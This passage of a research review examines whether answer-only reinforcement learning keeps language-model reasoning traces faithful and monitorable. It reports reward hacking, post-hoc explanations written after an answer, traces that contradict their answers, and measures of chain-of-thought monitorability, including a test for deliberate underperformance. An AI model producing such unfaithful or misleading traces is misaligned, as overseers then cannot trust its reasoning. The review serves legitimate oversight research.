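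### Whether reasoning determines the answer

For more ordinary tasks, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested causal use with two interventions. They replaced a model's reasoning steps with random ones, and they separately added a misleading remark to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They then sorted each model's behaviour on each task by which of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy:

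| Causal type | Random reasoning changes accuracy | Misleading instruction changes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

Fu and colleagues' ideal is a causal chain, in which the instruction leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. In the common-cause type, the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer the model already favours. The isolation type suggests that the model has memorised the answer.

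Five ordinary language models fitted the causal chain in 30% of cases on average, compared with 63% for five reasoning models. QwQ-32B, trained mainly with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with a mixture of methods, each fitted it on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces fitted it on three of six. The models differ in many ways besides training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

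A better test followed the same model through training. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on maths problems for 2,000 steps, starting once from the instruction-tuned version and once from the base version. They measured each intervention's effect as a percentage of the largest effect possible. The averages below cover two arithmetic tasks, a maths benchmark and three logic benchmarks:

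| Starting model | Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Tasks fitting the causal chain | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Instruction-tuned | Effect of random reasoning | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | Effect of misleading instruction | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Base | Tasks fitting the causal chain | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Base | Effect of random reasoning | 41.2% | 64.9% |
| Base | Effect of misleading instruction | 56.0% | 15.4% |

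Fu and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR strengthens the causal structure of reasoning needs qualifying for the instruction-tuned model. More tasks fitted the causal chain after RLVR because the misleading remark no longer had a significant effect, not because the answer depended more on the reasoning. The average effect of randomising the reasoning fell slightly, and without the addition task it fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. One of the three new causal chains, on the logic benchmark LogiQA, appeared because the remark's effect dropped from 3.1% to 1.9%, just enough to lose statistical significance.

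The base model's results support this case better. After GRPO, its answers depended more on its reasoning, mainly in arithmetic, where the effect rose from 5% to 98% on addition and from 48% to 80% on multiplication. The effect fell on two of the three logic benchmarks. GRPO may therefore make answers depend on reasoning where they barely did before, without strengthening a dependence that already exists.

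Training also made the instruction-tuned model harder to distract. Fu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to maths problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that uses neither letter. These additions reduced the model's accuracy by 39% before GRPO and by about 17% afterwards.

DeepSeek-R1 writes two stretches of reasoning, a long private one and then a shorter set of steps before the answer. Randomising the long one had no significant effect on any of the six tasks, and accuracy never fell by more than 2%. But Fu and colleagues kept the shorter steps unchanged, so the model could still get the answer from them. The test therefore can't rule out that the long reasoning affected the answer by shaping the shorter steps.

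Replacing all the reasoning with random text is also a blunt test. Subtler changes, such as deleting single steps or inserting errors as in the RFEval benchmark, could give different results. Yu and colleagues found that answer-only training did not reliably make traces more causally important, although the traces' importance did increase during RLVR when the model had first learned from a small set of good traces.

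### Recovering from bad examples

If answer-only rewards teach reasoning, they should repair a model that has learned to reason badly. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, with problems from GSM8K. They inserted errors into worked solutions and carried the wrong values through the later steps. One solution calculates 6 × 2 as 10.41722 and ends with 15.626 students in a class. Some training examples paired an incorrect trace with the right answer, and others paired a correct trace with a wrong answer, so the model was in effect learning to separate its reasoning from its answer.

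One study fine-tuned a model on 361 versions of a dataset, with up to 100% of the examples corrupted, then trained each resulting model with GRPO. Accuracy, measured as the chance of a right answer in two attempts, was 43.6% after fine-tuning on clean solutions and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO, both reached about 60%. The worst of the corrupted versions finished only 1.83 points below the clean one.

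Fine-tuning on eight short, wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applying GRPO gave 69.3%, compared with 35% for GRPO alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works.

Misra and colleagues scored only the final answers, so the experiment shows that the accuracy recovered but not that the traces did. It seems unlikely that such a small model could solve this many multi-step problems while its written arithmetic remained wrong. Still, a much more direct test would be to use a program to count the correct equations in the solutions before and after GRPO.

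GRPO may also have brought out an ability the model already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves performance by changing what a model outputs, while leaving its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. If so, the resulting traces would be no less useful, but "teaching" would be too strong a word for what the reward does.

### Readable reasoning in larger models

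All these training experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported on two of the company's much larger training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They measured how well another model, GPT-5 Thinking, could use what a model wrote to detect specific properties of its behaviour. Some tests check whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. Others use maths and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, and check whether one of those methods appears in the trace.

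The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly does not flag. A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25.

In both runs, average monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the traces. During o3's training, scores fell on three artificial tests. On two, this was probably because the model had begun to write less. The third tests whether a model underperforms on purpose, and o3 had come to do this so rarely that the score was unreliable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a filtering method that makes such estimates more robust to noise.

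These findings are evidence against the idea that large-scale reinforcement learning quickly makes reasoning unreadable. OpenAI cautions that they are only two data points and that much larger runs could have a different effect. The researchers did not compare answer-only rewards with an alternative. Their definition of monitorability also doesn't require a trace to be faithful, so a monitor might correctly infer from a trace that a model took a hint even if most of the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

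Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came closer to measuring sufficiency in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether answer-only rewards produced those qualities.

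### How much good reasoning has to help

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether good reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by enough to matter. With 16 responses per question, 40% of them correctly reasoned, the gap between a 0.9 success rate for correct reasoning and 0.3 for flawed reasoning is about three times the typical sampling error, so the better traces will usually score higher within a single group. If flawed reasoning succeeds at a rate of 0.85, the gap is about a third of the sampling error. A gap that small could still influence training over many questions, but a slight advantage for some other way of answering would be enough to cancel it.

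## The case that the task decides, and models that stop reasoning

A third group of researchers expects the effect of answer-only rewards to depend on the task. Training should preserve the reasoning if writing it out helps a model reach the reference answer, but the model may stop reasoning if a direct answer does just as well. In their study of outcome rewards, Yu and colleagues suggest that some of their models' traces stayed vague or unused because the models could solve the corresponding puzzles without reasoning.

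As with sound and flawed traces, an answer-only reward favours whichever kind of response is right more often, so training makes reasoning more common only if reasoning raises the model's current success rate. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it reasons and 55% when it answers directly, but with practice its reasoning would be right 90% of the time. The reward still favours direct answers, because the responses are sampled from the current model, which hasn't had that practice. The change is also hard to reverse, because once the model reasons in only one response in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a reasoned response to compare with the others.

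A model that stops reasoning may therefore not have found the best way to do the task. If it could have learned to do better with reasoning, stopping is a training failure; otherwise, it is efficient.

### One model trained both ways

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without reasoning. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and mark the answers. For each kind, they trained one copy that could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering and another that had to start its answer straight after the question. Both trained on 20,000 questions with the same settings.

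The researchers then grouped the puzzles by the quality of the reasoning copy's finished traces. On some puzzles, cutting the trace short barely changed the answer, and a separate reader could rarely recover the answer from the trace. On these puzzles, the reasoning copy ended up 5.3 percentage points less accurate on average than the copy that answered directly. On the others, the reasoning copy ended up 18 points more accurate. The task-based view predicts this pattern.

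In one extreme case, training Llama 3.2 3B on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, reduced its whole trace to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt's template. The model still followed the required format, but its trace no longer contained any reasoning.

At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues trained a model on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, the reasoning traces became longer and more detailed, and the answers depended more on them. The same reward had opposite effects on a puzzle the model could attempt without reasoning and on problems where it needed intermediate steps.

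But the researchers sorted the puzzles by how the traces turned out after training, rather than deciding in advance which ones required reasoning. A puzzle that required reasoning the model never learned to produce would end up in the same group as a puzzle that required none.

A further experiment suggests that this happened. The researchers chose eight kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus and matrix rotations, on which the traces had been almost entirely unused and uninformative. They collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they trained it with the usual answer-only reward. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them.

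Reasoning could therefore help on these puzzles, but the model had not discovered useful reasoning through its own attempts. The worked solutions may also have taught it something about the puzzles' rules, and a fairer comparison would have given the direct-answer copy the same number of solved examples. Still, even the largest set had only 512 solutions, compared with 20,000 questions in the reinforcement learning stage, so the solutions probably helped mainly by giving the model a method to improve on. The two copies' similar accuracy on these eight puzzles showed only that this model's own reasoning didn't help.

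### Traces that vanish before a long answer

The log-probability reward removes traces more completely than exact match usually does, but only when the reference answers are long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared MATH, which has short answers, with theorem proofs and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. The table gives the average trace length in tokens before and after training, and the perplexity of the reference answers, where lower is better. The last column is for a model fine-tuned on the answers without any trace.

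| Model and data | Trace before | Trace after | Perplexity after | Perplexity, fine-tuning without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, proofs | 474 | 9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen 3B, proofs | 226 | 5 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 3B, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 327 | 299 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 222 | 381 | 1.55 | 1.99 |

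On the proofs, the traces shrank to little more than their formatting, which takes up about five tokens. The models predicted the long answers exactly as well as the fine-tuned models did, so reinforcement learning had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. On MATH, the traces shrank early in training and then recovered, and the models predicted the answers better than the fine-tuned models did.

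Reasoning traces can persist through training without being useful. With the plain probability reward, Llama's traces on proofs stayed at about 470 tokens only because the reward was too small to teach the model anything.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues can partly explain the early shrinkage. Before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after a longer trace, on both MATH and proofs, so the log-probability reward initially favoured short traces. They suspect this is because the original model had learned to predict text without a trace before it. The correlation didn't appear with the plain probability reward, which squeezes all small probabilities towards zero, and traces on MATH didn't shrink under that reward either.

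It is harder to explain why the traces recovered only in MATH. Long traces may take longer to improve because the training algorithm has to identify which of many tokens helped. Short traces would then have an early advantage that disappears as the long ones catch up. If so, forcing the model to keep writing long traces should have helped. The researchers tried a penalty for each token a trace fell short of a minimum length, and separately a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Both kept the traces long but made performance worse.

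They also suggest that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer. A short answer has too few tokens for that, so the model must write its reasoning out first. They propose testing this with answers of intermediate lengths.

A simpler possibility is that the proof itself supplies the reasoning a trace would provide. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token from the correct text before it. By the middle of a proof, the model can use all the reference's earlier steps, which are probably better than any it would have written in a trace. It gets no such help when predicting a boxed number. If this is right, skipping the trace is an efficient way to predict proofs, but the result is little evidence of whether reasoning first would help a model write a correct proof of its own.

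The results may also depend on how long training lasts. Tang and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, JEPO, which scores a group of $G$ traces together:

$$R_{\text{JEPO}} = \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)$$

JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so one bad trace lowers the reward less. Suppose a model could write either two mediocre traces that each give the reference answer a probability of 0.1, or one good trace and one bad one that give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The ordinary reward, which is the average log-probability, is higher for the mediocre pair (−2.30) than for the mixed pair (−2.65). JEPO's reward is higher for the mixed pair (−1.37) than for the mediocre pair (−2.30). A model that is still learning to reason will often produce such a mixture.

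When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on proofs with JEPO, the traces still shrank, to 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen, and the models did no better than with fine-tuning. But they note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers. Skipping the trace may therefore be the best a model can do on a small training budget, even if reasoning would work better on a larger one.

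### Losing reasoning that had been useful

On one task at Netflix, reasoning already helped before reinforcement learning shortened it. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used language models to check, among other things, whether users' queries broke the company's sensitivity guidelines. The answer was yes or no, and the reference was a human annotator's judgement. They measured macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on the two labels, giving both equal weight even if one is rarer.

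Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.748 when it answered directly and 0.805 when it reasoned first. The researchers then trained it to reason with GRPO, rewarding only the correct label. Its responses shortened from about 300 tokens to about 170, and its score fell to 0.749, which erased nearly all the benefit of reasoning.

Dong and colleagues argue that guessing the label earned at least as much reward as reasoning, with much shorter responses. The reward didn't penalise length, but GRPO does favour short correct responses because it averages the update over a response's tokens. Each token in a correct 50-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token response. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this effect, but Qwen still scored only 0.758 with it, so the averaging was probably not the main cause.

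Macro-F1 may have fallen partly because the reward counted correct labels instead. If one label was much more common, the model could earn more reward by favouring it even as macro-F1 fell. The labels seem to have been unbalanced, since a later version of the model had an accuracy of 90.6% but a macro-F1 of only 0.851. The size of the fall is also odd, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run. The responses shortened only after about 70 of the 400 training steps, so an earlier checkpoint should have scored close to 0.805.

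The results on other tasks and models don't fit a simple version of the task-based view. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved with GRPO on all four tasks tested, while Qwen improved on only one and got worse on the other three. One of those three was checking whether a generated response met the sensitivity guidelines. Reasoning was already hurting Qwen on this task before training, when it scored 0.520 with reasoning and 0.561 without. If training had simply moved the model towards the better method, its score should have risen towards 0.561, but it fell to 0.493. Whether reasoning helps on a task, and whether training preserves that benefit, evidently depends on the model too.

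The researchers tried three ways to keep the traces long. In the formulas below, $r$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the response length in tokens, $L^*$ is a target length, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the length term. The scores are for Qwen on the query task.

| Training reward | Length | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | about 300 | 0.805 |
| $r$ only | about 170 | 0.749 |
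| $r$ plus a bonus that keeps growing with length | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| $r + \lambda \min(0, L - L^*)$ | about 990 | 0.760 |
| $r + \lambda L$ if the answer is correct and $L < L^*$, otherwise $r$ | about 980 | 0.851 |

With an unlimited length bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length. With a penalty for falling short of the target, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The most successful reward gave a length bonus only for correct answers. The researchers set a target of 1,000 tokens and a $\lambda$ of 0.0002, so a correct response received 1.034 if it had 170 tokens and 1.196 if it had 980. A wrong response received nothing at any length.

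This conditional bonus also helped Qwen judge whether a recommended title answered the user's query, a task where reasoning had made little difference before training. Qwen had scored 0.539 with reasoning and 0.544 without. Ordinary GRPO lowered its score to 0.519, while training with the bonus raised it to 0.572.

These gains are good evidence that ordinary GRPO had missed a better solution, but weaker evidence that the model needed the longer reasoning. A model could write 980 tokens of filler, guess correctly and still receive the whole bonus. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on the traces. They also reported no final score for a copy trained to answer directly, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

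### Learning from one lucky answer

A model can also stop reasoning on mathematics, where reasoning clearly helps. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single geometry question, repeated throughout training. A proper solution had to combine a pair of parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle. The model sometimes wrote only the boxed answer, 40, and got the full reward.

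Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, with most of the change in the first 20 steps. Its accuracy on other problems fell as well:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

The responses shortened before accuracy dropped, so the researchers recommend watching response length during training as an early warning.

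Skipping the reasoning was efficient on the training set, which contained only one question. Once the model had memorised the answer, reasoning could not earn it any more reward. Skipping it hurt the model's performance only on other questions. Whether reasoning earns more reward than a direct answer depends on the training questions, not on the wider task people want the model to do.

Training on one example doesn't usually cause this kind of collapse. The researchers did 30 such runs, ten on questions that the model solved in all eight attempts, ten on questions it solved in some and ten on questions it solved in none. All 20 runs on the first two kinds raised accuracy on MATH-500 above the initial 64.0%. Of the ten runs on the hardest questions, three never earned a reward, four raised accuracy and three lowered it, in one case to 48.0%.

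When the model can already solve a question by reasoning, most of its rewarded responses contain useful reasoning that training can reinforce. When it almost never succeeds, the effect of training depends on whether the rare rewarded response is a careful derivation or a bare guess. All 30 questions were mathematical, so whether training did harm depended more on the model's few early successes than on the type of task.

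Very small models may be especially prone to stop reasoning because their reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer. Le, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths problems and found that its responses sometimes shrank to as few as ten tokens, at the expense of correctness. But the reward wasn't only for correct answers. The model also earned points for including a whole number, so it could get part of the reward by writing little else. The collapse may have had more to do with this extra reward than with the reward for correct answers.

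### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Length doesn't reveal every case of skipped reasoning, because a model can decide on its answer first and then write an explanation. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this while training Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format. They used PPO, which predates GRPO and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

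The model first learned the format, then wrote long explanations of each option, and then shorter ones. Next, it began to open its trace with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and give its reasons afterwards, in a much shorter trace. Later it moved its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, leaving only the answer where the reasoning should have been. By the end of training it was again writing short explanations inside the tags, though it still sometimes stated the answer first.

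Language models write from left to right, so reasons that come after an answer can't have produced it. They could still lead the model to change its answer, but if the final answer repeats the one in the first line, the explanation has had no effect. Someone who reads only the explanation might mistake it for the model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that answering before reasoning is particular to multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists all the possible answers and guesses often succeed. They call the behaviour reward hacking, but the reward never required the model to reason before it chose. When they penalised early answers, the model worded them differently. It also answered early more often when they penalised wrong answers. They saw similar patterns in a seven-billion-parameter model.

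It isn't clear whether reasoning first would have made the model more accurate. The trained model did about as well on the medical exam questions as a copy fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and about eight percentage points better on 818 health questions from another benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning learned through reinforcement learning generalises better. But the two models differed in whether they reasoned and in how they were trained. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third copy, trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly, like the one in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

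### When skipping is efficient

Models don't need the same amount of reasoning for every question, so some shortening should do no harm. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. They grouped the questions by how often each model answered them correctly. On questions a model got right more than 75% of the time, or at most 25% of the time, the length of its reasoning had little effect on accuracy. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

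This suggests that a model can save tokens on questions it finds very easy or very hard. But the comparison was between shorter and longer traces, not between reasoning and no reasoning. The researchers also didn't control the length of each response, and a model may write more because it is stuck. Most importantly, they measured the benefit of reasoning at the models' current ability. Even if long traces don't help on a hard question today, they may still be worth learning to write, as Yu and colleagues showed with their eight puzzles.

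He and colleagues found, as the Netflix researchers had, that simple length rewards work badly. When they rewarded long responses, the models increasingly repeated themselves. When they rewarded short ones, Qwen3-4B's responses at first got shorter without losing accuracy, but later grew longer again, mainly because the incorrect responses got longer.

Their own method, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to encourage longer or shorter reasoning. It sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward for a response of length $L$ is then

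$$R_{\text{CARE}} = r + d \, \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they are equal. Suppose a model gives eight responses, and three of the four longer ones are correct but only one of the four shorter ones. CARE will then reward length on that question. The method improved accuracy by up to four percentage points over GRPO on one competition benchmark, and Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens on average than before training. Much of that model's original reasoning was evidently unnecessary. CARE would be less help to a model that had already stopped reasoning, because it would have no long traces to compare with the short ones.

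To show that skipping reasoning is efficient, researchers would need to compare a model that answers directly with the best reasoning model they can train, using questions from outside the training set. Matching a copy that reasons badly isn't enough. By this standard, the case of the single geometry question was a training failure, because the model lost accuracy that its reasoning had given it. Answer-only training on the eight puzzles was probably a failure too, since a few hundred worked solutions were enough to make reasoning useful. On proofs, skipping looks efficient for predicting the reference text on an ordinary training budget, but Tang and colleagues' longer runs suggest that this may change with more training. The task limits how much reasoning can help, but whether a model learns to use that help also depends on how well it reasons at the start and which of its early answers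 happen to be rewarded.

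## Reasoning that supports a different answer from the one given

When a trace contradicts its answer, readers can see that the two are detached. Most of the evidence comes from models that process images or video as well as text. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning trace ends with the trailer as the closer object, but its final answer is "traffic cone", which is correct.

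### How often it happens

In the broadest survey, Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen vision models, with two to seven billion parameters, using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and correct format. They trained each model separately on spatial questions, maths problems with images, and visual puzzles with a missing element. They then had early, middle and late versions of each model answer the training questions, producing about 719,000 responses. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of each reasoning trace and the final answer, and judged whether they matched.

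Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. The finished models had these inconsistency rates on test questions, in per cent:

| Model | Spatial (CVBench) | Maths (MathVision) | Maths (MathVista) | Puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | Puzzles (AlgoPuzzleVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 | 47.0 | 74.9 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 | 10.8 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 | 25.5 | 10.1 | 32.7 | 31.5 |
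| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 15.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 12.5 |

The judge counted traces that stated no answer as well as those that contradicted the final answer, so the 100% doesn't mean that the smallest model contradicted itself on every puzzle. This model got 51% of the puzzles right, and if all its traces had named an answer, some would surely have matched by chance, so most of them probably named none. The other models' rates also mix contradictions with missing conclusions.

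The inconsistency rate also depends on which responses are counted. When Cao and colleagues broke down Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVision responses by correctness, 60.7% of the total were inconsistent, compared with 15.8% otherwise. The lower figure probably leaves out responses without a readable trace or answer.

When the trace and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace. On PuzzleVQA, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses had an inconsistent trace with a correct answer, and 3.6% had one with a wrong answer. This fits the critics' view that answer-only training improves answers and neglects reasoning, but the comparison is biased towards the answer because a trace that reaches no conclusion can't be right.

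*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO on images and video. On MMVU, a set of video questions, 18.4% of the model's responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. If these labels are right, the model could have raised its accuracy from 63% to about 79% by giving the answers its traces supported. Training that rewards correct answers would normally capture some of such a large and easy gain, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

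### Whether training makes it worse

A high rate of inconsistency after training doesn't show that training caused it. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *Faithful GRPO*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 reasoning traces from a larger model, then trained it with GRPO on spatial questions, rewarding only the answer and the format. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, and inconsistency rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. On MindCube, which requires combining several images of a scene, inconsistency reached 57.1%.

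Another result in the same paper suggests why. The original Qwen model averaged 64.2% on these benchmarks when it answered directly but only 59.7% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning was making its answers worse, so GRPO could increase the reward by training the model to answer from the image despite what it had written. An answer-only reward should push a model away from its trace in this situation. Kancheti and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their figures well.

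Huang and colleagues found a much smaller change. They also started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it with GRPO on 9,200 image and video questions. The share of responses with consistent reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU and from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista. Human experts checked 50 responses from each benchmark and also found a fall on both, but the fall on MMVU, from 86% to 82%, was a difference of two responses.

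Both experiments began with a model that had just learned to imitate worked reasoning, so GRPO may have undone some of what it learned. In the study with the −11 example, Jia and colleagues trained the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses with both a correct answer and consistent reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Correct answers with inconsistent reasoning rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of responses, which accounts for nearly all of the net gain in accuracy. I find this the most worrying of these results because the starting model had so few such cases.

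In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple report the same drift. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions and tested it at intervals. Consistency generally fell as accuracy rose, even when they added geometry problems that call for explicit reasoning. Results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between training datasets, so a change of two or three points, like the one on MMVU, may not be reliable. The team also tested finished models from OpenAI and Google, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found them much more consistent than the open ones, so contradictory traces are evidently avoidable on these tasks.

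*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the CARE method for adjusting trace length) also reports low consistency after GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch first-person videos of everyday activities and choose the next action. GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one inconsistent response, the reasoning suggests moving a golf ball to the tee, but the answer is to hit it with the club. The paper gives no rate for the model before training, so the 57.9% can't show that GRPO lowered consistency.

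Chen and colleagues showed that the reward isn't the only cause of the mismatch between reasoning and answer. When they kept the same answer-only reward but removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, consistency rose to 70.0% and accuracy rose too. They argue that the penalty mostly constrains the reasoning because it is much longer than the answer, so the reasoning stays close to the original model's while the answers improve.

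### Rewarding agreement

If answer-only rewards permit contradictions, an obvious remedy is to reward consistency as well. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a question, trace and answer and estimate the probability that the trace supports the answer. It matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time. Simply adding its score to the answer reward causes a problem late in training, when most responses in a group are correct and differences in consistency dominate the advantages. CORA therefore computes the two advantages separately and then adds them:

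$$A = \alpha \, \frac{r_{\text{task}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{task}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{task}})} + \beta \, \frac{r_{\text{cons}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{cons}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{cons}})}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for answer and format, $r_{\text{cons}}$ is the consistency score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. On PuzzleVQA, this cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency from 16.3% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. Adding the rewards together first cut inconsistency further, to 0.6%, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. On MathVision, however, the method raised the smallest model's inconsistency from 47.0% to 54.8% and lowered its accuracy from 15.4% to 11.7%.

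Kancheti and colleagues treat consistency as a requirement instead. Their method maximises the usual reward while requiring consistent reasoning in at least 95% of correct responses. A weight $\lambda$ on the consistency advantage enforces this. After each batch, in which a share $c$ of the correct responses were consistent, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.05 \, (0.95 - c)$$

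The program keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 5. If 75% of the correct responses are consistent, $\lambda$ rises by 0.01 and keeps rising until the model meets the target. Only correct answers count towards $c$, because otherwise the model could meet the target by reasoning coherently towards wrong ones. Similar requirements cover whether the trace describes the image accurately. Inconsistency fell to 1.7%, and accuracy was 67.2%, two points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The training and the final test used different judge models, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy the judge that tested it.

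In GRPO-CARE, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the video, question and trace, and computes the average probability of the answer's tokens. Correct responses get a bonus if this probability is close to or above the average for the correct responses in their group. Consistency rose to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest test rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. Removing the drift penalty alone accounted for about half of the gain in consistency and two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. As with reference-likelihood rewards, a correct response with a bad trace can still earn the bonus if the copy can work out the answer from the video.

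Huang and colleagues test the trace by using it again, in a method called ACRE:

1. The model reads the video and a multiple-choice question, writes a trace and picks an option.
2. A program shuffles the options but keeps the trace.
3. The model picks again, without writing any new reasoning.
4. The program compares the two picks with each other and with the reference.

The consistency reward has four levels, which ACRE adds to the ordinary reward. With 1 for a correct first pick, and leaving out format, the totals are:

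| First pick | Second pick | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

ACRE raised average accuracy from GRPO's 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks, and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two maths benchmarks. But its reward hardly penalises inconsistency when the first answer is right. The reward matters more when the first answer is wrong, because a trace that leads to the right answer on the second attempt still gets 0.9. Part of the gain may therefore come from drawing two answers per trace, which gives a better estimate of the trace's value, as Wang and colleagues found with plans for maths problems.

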